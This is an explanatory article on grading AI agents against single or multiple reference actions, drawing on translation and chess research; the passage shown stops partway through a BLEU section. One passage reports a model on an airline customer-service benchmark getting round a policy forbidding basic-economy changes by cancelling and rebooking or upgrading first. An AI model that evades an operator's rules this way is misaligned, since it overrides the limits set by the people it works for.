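# Scoring Agent Actions When Many Different Actions Are Acceptable

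## What does it mean for several actions to be acceptable?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicking a button, sending a message, or changing a database record. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. One easy rule is to record a person doing the task once and check whether the agent does the same. This works when a task has exactly one right action. But many tasks have several, so an agent can do something sensible and still be marked wrong because the person did something else. Researchers in machine translation and dialogue faced the same problem earlier, since a sentence has many good translations and a remark has many good replies.

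If a customer asked a travel agent program to move a flight by one day, several actions would be acceptable. The program could change the ticket, ask the customer about a change fee first, or cancel the booking and make a new one at the same price. It would be unacceptable to refuse, or to buy a second ticket and keep the first.

### States, actions and scores

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn from reward. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including the request and everything that has happened so far. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in a state, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of actions it takes on a task. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's way of choosing actions. It gives every action a probability in every state.

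The *acceptable set* $A^*(s)$ contains all the actions that would be correct in state $s$, whether or not anyone has written them down. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines such a set for agents that operate phone and web screens. Similarly, in learning theory, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines a prediction as valid if it is in the set of correct labels. The acceptable set depends on the state, so it changes as the task goes on. For example, once the customer has agreed to the fee, asking about it again is no longer acceptable.

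A *reference*, $r(s)$, is an action that a person recorded as correct. Suppose that for the flight it is "change the ticket". The *match score* is the share of cases in which the agent's action $a$ equals the reference:

$$\mathrm{Match}(\pi) = \Pr\big(a = r(s)\big)$$

The *validity rate* is the share of cases in which the action lies in the acceptable set:

$$\mathrm{Valid}(\pi) = \Pr\big(a \in A^*(s)\big)$$

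Here $s$ ranges over the benchmark's states and $a$ over the policy's choices in them. A benchmark designer wants to know the validity rate, and the match score estimates it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) defines the same two quantities for questions put to language models and calls the validity rate "true performance".

The two numbers come apart through two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is an acceptable action marked wrong, and a *false acceptance* is an unacceptable action marked right. If both count as shares of all cases, then

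$$\mathrm{Valid}(\pi) - \mathrm{Match}(\pi) = \text{false rejections} - \text{false acceptances},$$

because acceptable actions that match the reference appear in both scores and cancel. Yang and colleagues assume that the recorded action is always acceptable. False acceptances then vanish, a match is good evidence, and a non-match is ambiguous: the agent may have blundered, or it may have picked another acceptable action. The assumption is a convenience, though. The same paper describes recorded screen trajectories as inevitably noisy, with wrong action types and misplaced click coordinates. Where references are wrong, the errors can offset each other. A benchmark with 10% false rejections and 10% false acceptances gives a match score exactly equal to the validity rate while marking a fifth of the cases wrongly.

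### Four situations that look alike

Suppose a grader has a list of possible right answers for the flight: change, ask, rebook. The same list could mean several things, which call for different scores. All three actions may be correct. Only one may be correct, and the grader does not know which. The airline and its customers may disagree about what counts as correct. Or the actions may differ in value, and the list holds those above some threshold.

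### Plural facts and ignorance

In *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, Couso and Dubois (2014) make a general distinction between sets whose members are all correct and sets that express uncertainty about which member is correct. They call the first kind ontic. An ontic set precisely describes a plural fact, such as the languages a person speaks. They call the second kind epistemic, because it describes someone's incomplete knowledge. For example, someone with only a rough idea of when a president was born can give an interval of dates, of which one is right, and the interval will probably change with more information. In lecture slides for the BFA Society (2019), Dubois illustrates the difference with a person who speaks English *and* French but has English *or* French nationality at birth, exactly one of the two.

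The two readings use the same mathematical notation, and Couso and Dubois show that ordinary statistics go wrong when they are mixed up. If the data record the set of languages each person speaks, the share of people who speak English is exactly the share whose set includes English. If the data instead record each person's height as an interval, they give only bounds on how many people fall in a certain range. The lower bound is the number of people whose interval lies wholly inside the range, and the upper bound is the number whose interval overlaps it.

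The same arithmetic carries over to grading. Let the program change the ticket for each of 100 customers. If changing, asking and rebooking are all correct for all of them, the validity rate is 100%. Now alter the story: company rules require the program to ask whenever there is a fee and to change the ticket at once when there is none, and the booking records often omit the fee. Each customer has one correct action. Say the records settle 40 cases in favour of changing and 10 in favour of asking, and leave 50 open. The validity rate then lies somewhere between 40% and 90%. If $E(s)$ is the set of actions that might be the correct one,

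$$\Pr\big(E(s) = \{a\}\big) \le \mathrm{Valid}(\pi) \le \Pr\big(a \in E(s)\big).$$

To report 90% would be to treat ignorance as a plural fact. Splitting the open cases evenly gives 65%, which looks like a compromise but depends on how finely someone has listed the actions. Divide "change" into "change online" and "change by phone", and an even split gives changing two thirds of the open cases instead of half. Couso and Dubois raise this instability against uniform probabilities in general. (Research on partial labels, where each training example comes with several labels of which one is true, starts from this don't-know situation.)

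The program can take only one of the flight actions, but more than one can be acceptable. Changing and rebooking can both be fine for the same ticket, so acceptable actions are more like the languages a person speaks than like possible birth dates, only one of which can be right. A rough test is whether learning more about the same state would cut the list down to one action. Learning about the fee does that in the altered story. In the original example, learning more about the booking would not, because all three actions are fine.

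The usual agent benchmark combines the two readings, because several actions are acceptable and most of them are unknown to the grader. Couso and Dubois note that representing incomplete knowledge of such a set requires a set of possible sets, only one of which is the true one. The reference "change the ticket" rules out only the sets that lack that action. If the reference actions are all acceptable, the match score is therefore a lower bound on the validity rate, which could be as high as 100%.

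### Rival standards

Sometimes the grader has every fact and the trouble is the rule. Anthropic describes a real case, close to the invented one, in the system card (the published account of a model's tests) for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark τ²-bench simulates customer service, and its airline policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets. The model found ways round this. It cancelled and rebooked, or it upgraded the cabin class, which the policy allows, and then changed the flight, which the policy allows for the higher class. The grading rubric expected a refusal and the attempts lost marks. (No such policy exists in the invented example, which is why refusing is wrong there.)

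Anthropic has published two views on whether such marks are deserved. The system card treats the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, mentions a flight-booking loophole that the same model found in the same benchmark, but concludes that the model "actually came up with a better solution for the user".

The choice also affects rankings. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% (a footnote elsewhere in the card gives 67.9%) and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On a version that Anthropic corrected, Opus 4.5 led by about ten points, 87.8% to 77.4%. The corrections also addressed other faults in task setup and grading, so the loopholes account for an unknown part of the change.

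Guerdan and colleagues handle such cases with a valid response set, which pools every response that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. In their example, raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may hear an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch rater may hear a slur from the Second World War, so the valid set contains both yes and no. Pooling is fair to the model, but when both answers to a yes-or-no question pass, the question can't be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. A pooled set for the airline would likewise accept both refusing and rebooking.

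It seems better to report a separate validity rate for each standard. A program that always rebooks would score 100% under a rule that forbids only direct changes and 0% under a rule that forbids every route to a change. The average, 50%, is meaningful only if someone has decided how much weight each standard should get. Sometimes the disagreement can be settled in advance. When Anthropic spelled out that the policy was meant to prevent any path to modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. How to treat raters who still disagree after reading the same instructions is part of testing judges.

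Guerdan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous instructions, which have more than one reading, from vague ones, which leave a boundary unclear. The boundary is hardest to set when the actions lie on a scale.

### Good enough

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, meaning how well things turn out on average if the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards. The lost value of an action is its distance from the best one available:

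$$L(s,a) = \max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)$$

An acceptable set can then consist of the actions within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$A_\varepsilon(s) = \{a : L(s,a) \le \varepsilon\}$$

For the flight, with invented losses to the customer:

| Action | Lost value (euros) | Acceptable at a margin of 10 | Acceptable at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the ticket | 0 | yes | yes |
| Ask about the fee first | 2 | yes | yes |
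| Cancel and rebook | 5 | yes | no |
| Refuse | 60 | no | no |
| Buy a second ticket, keep the first | 180 | no | no |

Suppose one program always rebooks, while another changes the ticket nine times in ten and buys a second ticket the tenth time. Against the reference "change the ticket", the first program gets a match score of 0% and the second gets 90%. The second program's validity rate is also 90%, whether the margin is 10 euros or 3, but the first program's is 100% with a margin of 10 and 0% with a margin of 3. The ranking by validity rate therefore depends on the margin. Average lost value, which needs no margin, is 5 euros for the first program and 18 for the second. However, an average gives one loss of 180 euros the same weight as ninety losses of 2, and most customers would not see these as equivalent.

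Chess players have scored moves by lost value for years, because chess engines assign a value to every legal move. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared the moves people played in tournament games with the evaluations of the engine Rybka 3. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated around 2700, close to world-champion level, chose the engine's first move only 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for players rated around 1600. The stronger group lost an average of 0.056 pawns a move and the weaker group 0.137, on a scale that shrinks differences when one side is well ahead. The groups therefore differ by a factor of about 2.4 in lost value, but only 1.3 in how often they matched the engine's first move. This is partly because of ties. According to the University at Buffalo's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* slides, Rybka gives two or more moves the same top value in more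 than 10% of cases. Some of the strong players' apparent losses may also be the engine's mistakes, since Regan and Haworth estimate its strength at the depth they used as roughly 2650 to 2700.

A score can combine an action's rank with how close it is to the best action. One score in Regan's course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, gives credit for any of a chess engine's top three moves that is at most half a pawn worse than the best. Regan considers this score the most reflective of chess skill overall.

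Lost value should be measured in a unit that reflects how much the loss matters. The chess site Lichess converts engine evaluations into winning chances before it scores a move, because the same loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) matters much more in an equal game than in a won one. By its formula, losing 300 centipawns cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 25% in an equal position, but only from about 99% to 96% for a player who is ahead by 1200. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about medicine, where different doses may do equally well for survival and a clinician could choose among them. A fixed margin of five percentage points of survival is small for a patient with a 95% chance but halves the chance of a patient with 10%. The paper instead uses a proportional margin, which keeps actions worth at least a fraction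 $1-\zeta$ of the best achievable value in that state.

Where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions remains a choice. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) labels a chess move a blunder if it lowers the winning probability by ten percentage points or more, so a move that lowers it by 9.9 points passes. According to *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, human annotators routinely disagree with the engine near the cutoff, often for sound practical reasons, and scoring there would measure agreement with the cutoff. Chess positions with few pieces don't require a margin, because complete tables list the outcome under best play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts a move as an error only if it worsens that outcome, so in a won position every move that keeps the win is acceptable.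 There is no such table or engine for moving a flight, so somebody would have to supply the euro figures and defend them.

Small losses also add up along a trajectory. One simple rule accepts every action whose value, assuming perfect choices from then on, is within 5% of the best. Tang and colleagues show that this rule fails because the later choices will also lose up to 5% each. On a ten-step task with a reward only at the end, an agent that loses 5% at every step keeps $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the value it could have had, even though the rule accepted each step. Their method instead judges an action by the worst that can follow if all later actions also come from the acceptable set. The simpler rule needs a tighter margin on long tasks than on short ones.

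## What goes wrong when an agent is graded against one recorded action?

The easiest way to test an agent that operates a phone or computer is to replay a recorded session. A person carries out the task once while a tool saves each action and a screenshot of the moment before it. For each screenshot in order, a grading program gives the agent the task, the screenshot and the actions taken so far, prompts the agent for the next action, and compares the answer with the recorded one. Researchers call this *offline* grading, because no app is running and the agent's choices have no effect. In *online* grading, the agent controls a live device, and each action determines the next screen.

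Offline grading is quick and repeatable, but the agent never sees the results of its own actions. If it makes a mistake at the third step, or does something sensible that the recorded person did not do, the fourth screenshot still shows the screen that the person's correct action led to.

Benchmarks report results in two ways. The step score, which is the same as the match score, is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the reference. The task score counts a task as completed only if every step matches, so false rejections lower this score much more. An agent that never makes a mistake but departs from the recording at one step in ten has a step score of 90%. If the departures occur at random, it is credited with completing only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of ten-step tasks.

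### When two actions count as the same

Two people who tap the same button rarely hit the same pixel, so comparing an agent's action with a recorded one requires some tolerance. GUI-Libra applies three tests. The action must have the recorded type, such as a click or a scroll. A click must land inside a box around the recorded target. Any typed text must have a word-level F1 score above 0.5 against the recorded text, where F1 combines the share of typed words that are in the recorded text with the share of recorded words that the agent typed. An action that fails any of these tests gets no credit for accuracy.

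These tests accept small variations on the recorded action, but they give no credit for a different action that has the same result. If the person tapped a search icon and the agent presses Enter, the action types differ and the agent scores zero. The tolerance can also let mistakes through. If the recorded text is "flight to Paris on Monday" and the agent types "flight to Paris on Tuesday", four of the five words match, so F1 is 0.8 and the agent's text passes even though the day is wrong.

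Errors in the recorded actions can also be common. Yang and colleagues report errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, a widely used collection of phone sessions. They corrected the labels before using the data as a test.

Some agents call tools instead of touching a screen. A tool is a function in another program, such as one that looks up a booking, and the recording is a list of expected calls. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's toolkit for building agents, describes three rules for comparing the agent's calls with that list. The exact rule allows no extra, missing or reordered calls. The in-order rule requires all the expected calls in the expected order but permits others in between. The any-order rule requires all the expected calls and ignores their order. For each request, the agent gets 1 if its calls satisfy the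 chosen rule and 0 if they don't, and the final score is the average.

Suppose the flight program from the earlier example should look up the booking, check the fee and change the ticket. It must check the fee before changing the ticket, so that the customer can still say no.

| What the program calls | Acceptable? | Exact | In-order | Any-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up, check fee, change | yes | pass | pass | pass |
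| Look up, view seat map, check fee, change | yes | fail | pass | pass |
| Look up, change, check fee | no | fail | fail | pass |
| Look up, check fee, buy second ticket, change | no | fail | pass | pass |
| Look up, check fee, cancel, rebook | yes | fail | fail | fail |

The looser rules remove some false rejections and add false acceptances. They relax the requirements on order and extra calls, but none of them accepts cancelling and rebooking, because all three still require every call on the list. This fixes the method, which suits some of the uses that ADK lists for this kind of matching in general, such as checking that an update has not changed the agent's behaviour on established cases or that the agent follows a prescribed workflow. The recorded path may be the only acceptable one in those cases, but it usually isn't for an open-ended request.

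### How far the match score can mislead

Yang and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. With $r(s)$ for the reference in state $s$, the reward for an action $a$ is

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = r(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They call this reward *partially verifiable*, because a 1 can be trusted if the references are sound, while a 0 is ambiguous. What the reward misses is the probability that the agent picks an acceptable action nobody recorded:

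$$\eta_\pi(s) = \pi\big(A^*(s) \setminus \{r(s)\} \mid s\big)$$

The backslash removes the reference from the acceptable set. The validity rate is the match score plus $\bar\eta_\pi$, the average of this probability over the recorded states.

The match score can rank a worse agent above a better one. Suppose the recorded action is to tap a search icon, and pressing Enter works just as well. The first agent taps the icon half the time and presses Enter the other half, so it has a match score of 0.5, an $\eta$ of 0.5 and a validity rate of 1. The second taps the icon 60% of the time and closes the app the other 40%, so it has a match score of 0.6, an $\eta$ of 0 and a validity rate of 0.6. The match score ranks the second agent higher. But over five such steps in a row, where one bad action ruins the task, the first agent always succeeds and the second succeeds about 8% of the time.

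Yang and colleagues then ask what a match score on recorded screens can guarantee about success on a live device. Their answer is a lower bound:

$$J(\pi) \ge 1 - H \cdot C(\pi) \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{Match}(\pi) - \bar\eta_\pi\big)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent completes the task, and $H$ is the largest number of steps it may take. The bracket is the share of unacceptable actions on recorded screens. $C(\pi)$ measures how far the agent strays from those screens:

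$$C(\pi) = \max_t \sup_s \frac{d_{\pi,t}(s)}{d_\mu(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$, and the denominator is that state's share of the recorded data. $C$ is the largest such ratio over all steps and recorded states.

If every failed attempt contains at least one unacceptable action, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of an unacceptable action at each step. The recordings give the average probability of an unacceptable action on recorded screens. At any step, the agent's probability is at most $C$ times that average, because no screen comes up more than $C$ times as often for the agent as in the recordings. Adding up $H$ steps gives the bound.

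To put numbers into it, take a task with five steps and five different screens, and suppose that every acceptable alternative leads to the same next screen as the reference. Each screen makes up a fifth of the recorded data. An agent that follows the path is certain to be on a given screen at its step, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1/5, and $C$ is 5. The product $H \cdot C$ is 25. Three agents with the same match score then get very different guarantees:

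| Match score | Acceptable but unrecorded | Unacceptable | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 1% | 75% |
| 70% | 27% | 3% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | none (the formula gives −25%) |

A grader with one reference per step can measure only the first column. Without the second column, a guarantee of 75% would require a match score of 99%.

The bound is also very loose, because the formula applies the worst ratio found anywhere to every step. In this example, an agent that errs at 1% of steps makes 0.05 errors per attempt on average, so it succeeds at least 95% of the time, while the bound guarantees only 75%. The formula is useful for showing which quantities matter, but much less useful for calculating a success rate.

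The bound also requires every screen the agent reaches to appear somewhere in the recordings. Pressing Enter instead of tapping an icon may meet this condition, but the bound doesn't apply when an alternative opens an unrecorded screen, and those alternatives are often the ones that matter most. The assumption about failed attempts can also be wrong, because an agent can take a long but sensible route and run out of steps.

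By this result, a match score is good enough for comparing agents when $C$ stays within limits for all of them and $\bar\eta_\pi$ is small or roughly equal. These conditions are easy to meet on a maths problem with one known answer, which has a single step and no acceptable alternatives, but hard to meet when two agents with different habits use the same phone.

### What training does with false rejections

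The same reward can train an agent as well as grade it. Yang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each recorded screen, the model generates a group of actions, eight in their experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each action's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is called the action's advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

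Suppose two of the eight proposals tap the recorded icon, three press Enter and three close the app. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two taps each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six proposals each get about −0.58, so training discourages pressing Enter as much as closing the app. Over many screens, this pushes the model towards one person's habits.

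The first remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, which in this case is a model already trained to imitate the recordings. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Much recent work drops this term, but Yang and colleagues argue that it is worth keeping when the reward rejects good actions. If the starting policy departs from the reference with average probability $\bar\delta$, and the divergence in every state is at most $\varepsilon$, then

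$$\bar\eta_\pi \le \bar\delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

When $\bar\delta$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, at most 20% of the agent's choices can be acceptable but unrecorded. The match score becomes a better guide partly because the agent is less free to take other acceptable actions, and the agent doesn't learn from the penalty that pressing Enter is acceptable.

In practice the formula guarantees less than this. The smallest starting model matched only 44.5% of the test steps on AndroidControl-v2, the corrected phone data, so its $\bar\delta$ was probably above one half. A companion formula limits $C$, but it adds the term $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rarest recorded screen's share of the data. If each of the 40,000 training steps showed a different screen, the term would be 40,000 for a five-step task with the same $\varepsilon$. The evidence for the penalty therefore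 has to come from experiments.

The second remedy shrinks the negative updates and leaves the positive ones alone. Yang and colleagues multiply each negative advantage by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa \hat p,\ 1),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that matched the reference, and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are settings that the developer chooses. If both are 0.5, the group above has a $\hat p$ of 0.25 and a $\lambda$ of 0.625, so pressing Enter gets −0.36 instead of −0.58. The idea is that when most proposals match the reference, the few that don't are more likely to be real mistakes and deserve the full penalty. But this is a rule of thumb. Few matches can mean that the screen offers many good actions, or that the model has no idea what to do, and the formula treats both cases alike. Closing the app gets the same discount as pressing Enter.

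Yang and colleagues tested each remedy by training with and without it. They measured the match score on AndroidControl-v2 and live success on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks that checks the state of the app instead of the steps the agent took.

| Remedy | Model size (parameters) | Match score, AndroidControl-v2 | Live success, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | 3 billion | 49.8% → 55.8% | 21.7% → 25.2% |
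| Smaller negative updates | 4 billion | 59.8% → 62.3% | 39.1% → 42.6% |

Each gain on AndroidWorld is only about four tasks, which could easily be luck. The second remedy also raised success on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, from 22.2% to 24.4%. Both remedies are sensitive to their settings. With a drift penalty ten times as strong, success on AndroidWorld fell back to 21.7%, and with one fifty times as strong, it fell to 20.0%. Most of the smallest model's improvement came from reinforcement learning without any penalty, which raised its live success from 13.0% to 21.7%.

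Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence when they tested how well offline scores predict live ones. They saved models at intervals during training and compared their scores on AndroidControl, the offline test, with those on AndroidWorld, the live one. The correlation was 0.89 for models trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. In the runs without it, the training reward kept rising while both test scores fell. The correlations rest on less evidence than the number of points suggests, because the comparison pools two model sizes and models saved from one run resemble each other. It is also unclear how much of the decline came from false rejections, and ordinary overfitting probably played a part. The offline test used one reference per step too, so an agent that had merely copied the demonstrators more closely should have done better on it.

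### Recording several actions for each step

A more direct solution is to record more of the acceptable actions. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) did this in *MobiBench* for 508 tasks in 66 phone apps. They kept one default path per task and listed several acceptable actions at each screen along it. Recording every complete path would have been much more work, because the number of paths multiplies with each choice. They estimate that doing so for the tasks taken from AndroidWorld would have required visiting about 6,533 screens instead of 991.

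In pilot studies, annotators struggled to choose a default among several good actions and to list alternatives from scratch, but they were good at spotting wrong entries in a list. Im and colleagues therefore took tasks and default paths from four existing datasets and had two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, propose actions that could reasonably move each task forward. Then 27 non-expert annotators added actions the models had missed and removed wrong or redundant ones. Three people checked each step independently, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

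The finished dataset has 4,173 screenshots and 12,339 acceptable actions, or about 2.95 per step. Screens with more buttons and fields tended to have more acceptable actions. Im and colleagues infer that a dataset with one reference action per step can have up to a 66% chance of penalising an acceptable action. That figure is $1 - 1/2.95$, which is right for an agent that picks evenly among the acceptable actions. But most agents pick some actions more often than others, and these are often the ones people choose. The count also depends on how finely actions are divided. For example, the models were instructed to treat clicking on a search box and typing into it as separate options.

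At each step, the agent passes if its action is on the list of accepted actions. The grader then shows the next screen of the default path and rewrites the agent's history as if the agent had taken the default action. A single unlisted action fails the whole task.

Im and colleagues compared four ways of grading the same agent on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. The agent, m3a, ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Three people judged its live attempts and agreed with each other 93% of the time. The table gives the success rates, averaged over three runs. "Simple" tasks average at most 25 elements per screen, and "complex" ones average more than 40.

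| Grading method | Simple (43 tasks) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, one path | 20.93% | 6.5% | 29.16% | 16.18% |
| Offline, several actions per step | 41.86% | 21.73% | 47.91% | 33.97% |
| Live, AndroidWorld's own checks | 44.57% | 23.18% | 14.58% | 30.63% |
| Live, human evaluators | 46.51% | 24.39% | 17.36% | 32.27% |

When graded against one recorded path, the agent gets half the score that human evaluators gave it. Long tasks are affected most. On tasks with twelve or more steps, the agent scored 0% against the single path, but human evaluators judged that it had completed 24.52% of them. Listing several acceptable actions for each step brings the overall score within two percentage points of the human one.

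Im and colleagues report this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, on a par with the 94.90% of AndroidWorld's own checks. The 94.72% appears to come from comparing only the two overall success rates, since the gap between 33.97% and 32.27% is 5.3% of the human figure, and subtracting that from 100% gives almost exactly the reported agreement. It therefore doesn't show that the two methods agreed on 94.72% of tasks, and the breakdown suggests that they didn't. The offline method counts about three fewer successes than people did on the simple and moderate tasks and about five more on the complex ones, so the errors partly cancel in the total.

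The overestimate on complex tasks is large, 47.91% against 17.36%, and Im and colleagues trace it to the default path, since people who record a task tend to take the shortest route. Suppose the task is to add an event to a calendar, and the person recording it tapped a plus button that opens the form at once. The agent opens a menu instead, which is acceptable but leads through three more screens. On a live phone, it would have to get through all three. Offline, it gets credit for opening the menu and is then shown the form, so it skips those screens. Busy screens offer more such detours, which fits the pattern in the table.

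The one-path row supports this explanation. It also overestimates success on complex tasks, 29.16% against 17.36%, even though it accepts only one action per step. Both offline methods put the agent back on the recorded path after every step. But there are only 16 complex tasks, so the gap between 47.91% and 17.36% is about eight successes against three.

The method is also too strict about mistakes an agent could recover from. On a live phone, an agent can open the wrong screen, go back and still finish the task, but MobiBench fails it at the first wrong action. This may explain why the scores on simpler tasks come out slightly low. A fixed set of screenshots also can't test how an agent deals with a crash or an unexpected pop-up.

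One-path grading also distorts comparisons between models. With the best set-up that Im and colleagues found for each model, GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of tasks and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 32.68%, a lead of ten percentage points. On a dataset with one path per task, the same two set-ups scored 27.36% and 23.03%, a lead of just over four points. The better model lost more because the grader rejected more of its correct solutions. If that holds generally, one-path grading will make progress look slower than it is.

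Even when the grader accepts several actions per step, a task score can depend heavily on one or two steps. GUI-Owl, a small model built for phones, completed none of the tasks under the full rules. When Im and colleagues left out the steps that open the app and declare the task finished, it completed 36.22%. They suspect that such models see too few examples of these steps in training, because each occurs only once per task.

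### Do better offline scores predict live success?

In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for desktop computers, called AgentNetBench. Its 100 tasks on Windows and macOS average almost 18 steps. They wrote several acceptable options for each step by hand instead of filtering a model's suggestions, and they removed redundant actions from the recordings. To match, a click must land inside a box and a keyboard shortcut must be identical, while typed text is compared by edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two strings). The agent must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

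AgentNetBench scores each step separately, so an unlisted action loses credit for only that step, whereas a task score would fail the whole task. Even so, the step score differs widely from the success rate on live tasks. The comparison below uses OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of live computer tasks, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

| Model | Step score, AgentNetBench | Live success, OSWorld-Verified |
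|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

The offline and live rankings broadly agree, and Wang and colleagues describe a clear positive correlation, but the gaps between agents differ. OpenAI's agent is only six points ahead of the larger Qwen model offline, yet it completes about six times as many live tasks. OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B also swap places between the two rankings. Wang and colleagues trained their own models on other sessions from the same collection as the test, which they say raises those models' offline scores. Grading against several reference actions per step can't remove this advantage, because it comes from training on the demonstrators' habits and the test's format.

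A comparison of offline and live results should also use the same model for both. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its agent's results as superior on offline planning benchmarks but competitive in live environments. However, most of the offline results come from a version trained only on examples, while the live results come from a version with additional reinforcement learning. The weaker live results therefore can't be attributed to the difference in grading alone.

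### Letting the agent keep its own path

MobiBench's main weakness is that it discards the consequences of the agent's choice. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) preserves some of them without a live device. It has 249 phone tasks that older people in China described in their own words. For 119 of these, in areas such as payments and ride-hailing where live tests would be risky or unstable, annotators recorded several ways of completing each task. A program then merged the recordings into a graph. Each node is a screen, each arrow is an action that someone took there, and matching screens from different recordings become a single node.

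During grading, the agent follows the arrows it chooses. It succeeds if it reaches the final node and declares the task finished. An agent that takes a longer recorded route must complete it and can't jump back to an easier one, as it can in MobiBench. Merging also creates paths that nobody recorded in full. If two people reached the same results page by different routes and then continued differently, the graph contains four complete paths from two recordings.

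Merging recordings can also let an agent reach the end without having done everything the task required. The program identifies equivalent screens by features such as their layout and key text, but screens that look alike can follow different earlier actions. For example, the user may already have applied a discount in one recording but not in the other. An agent could then cross between the recordings and miss a required step.

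The graph is probably more often too small. If an agent takes an acceptable action that no annotator took, the graph has no arrow for it and the agent fails. Zhan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why agents scored lower on the graphs than on the benchmark's 130 live tasks, where a model judged whether they had succeeded. Qwen3-VL-Plus had the best live result, 76.15%, but completed only about 16% of the graph tasks. UI-Venus-1.5 had the best graph result, 31.09%, and scored 50.77% live. But the two sets contain different tasks in different apps, so these figures can't show how much of the drop comes from missing arrows and how much from harder tasks. Separating the two would require running the same tasks both ways, as Im and colleagues did.

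## What did machine translation learn from using several references?

Translation researchers were recording several correct answers for each test item more than twenty years before MobiBench did so for phone agents. They expected each extra answer, or reference, to make the scores more trustworthy. Sometimes it did, but the benefit depended on how the references differed and how the scoring program combined them.

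### How BLEU works

*BLEU*, a 2002 paper by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed an automatic substitute for human judges of translation. Its score, also called BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), became the dominant one in the field. To compute it, a program compares a machine's translation, called the candidate, with one or more human translations of the same text.

The program first lists every sequence of one to four words in the candidate. For each length, it calculates the precision, which is the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in at least one reference. A sequence's position in the sentence doesn't matter.

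The program also limits how often a sequence can count, which Papineni and colleagues call clipping. Without a limit, the candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat". The limit is the highest number of times the sequence occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in "The cat is on the mat" and once in a second reference, "There is a cat on the mat", so the limit is two and the precision drops from 7/7 to 2/7.

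The precision for length $n$ covers the whole test set:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped matches of length } n}{\text{all candidate sequences of length } n}$$

Single words mostly show whether the candidate has the right content, and longer sequences show whether it reads fluently. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, takes the fourth root, and applies a length penalty, BP:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\big)$$

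Here $c$ is the total length of the candidates, and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each candidate. The penalty is needed because a candidate as short as "of the" could get perfect precision.

Recall, the share of the references' words that the candidate contains, is a more obvious remedy for short candidates, but it can reward bad translations when there are several references. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" has the highest recall because it contains every word they used, yet it is a worse translation than any of theirs. A good translation uses only one of the options, just as a good agent takes only one of the acceptable actions.

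### A perfect score for the opposite meaning

BLEU is designed to let a candidate translation match phrases from several references. In one of Papineni and colleagues' examples, a good translation shares "It is a guide to action" with one reference and "of the party" with another, and 17 of its 18 words match a reference. But BLEU does not check whether phrases matched from different references belong together.

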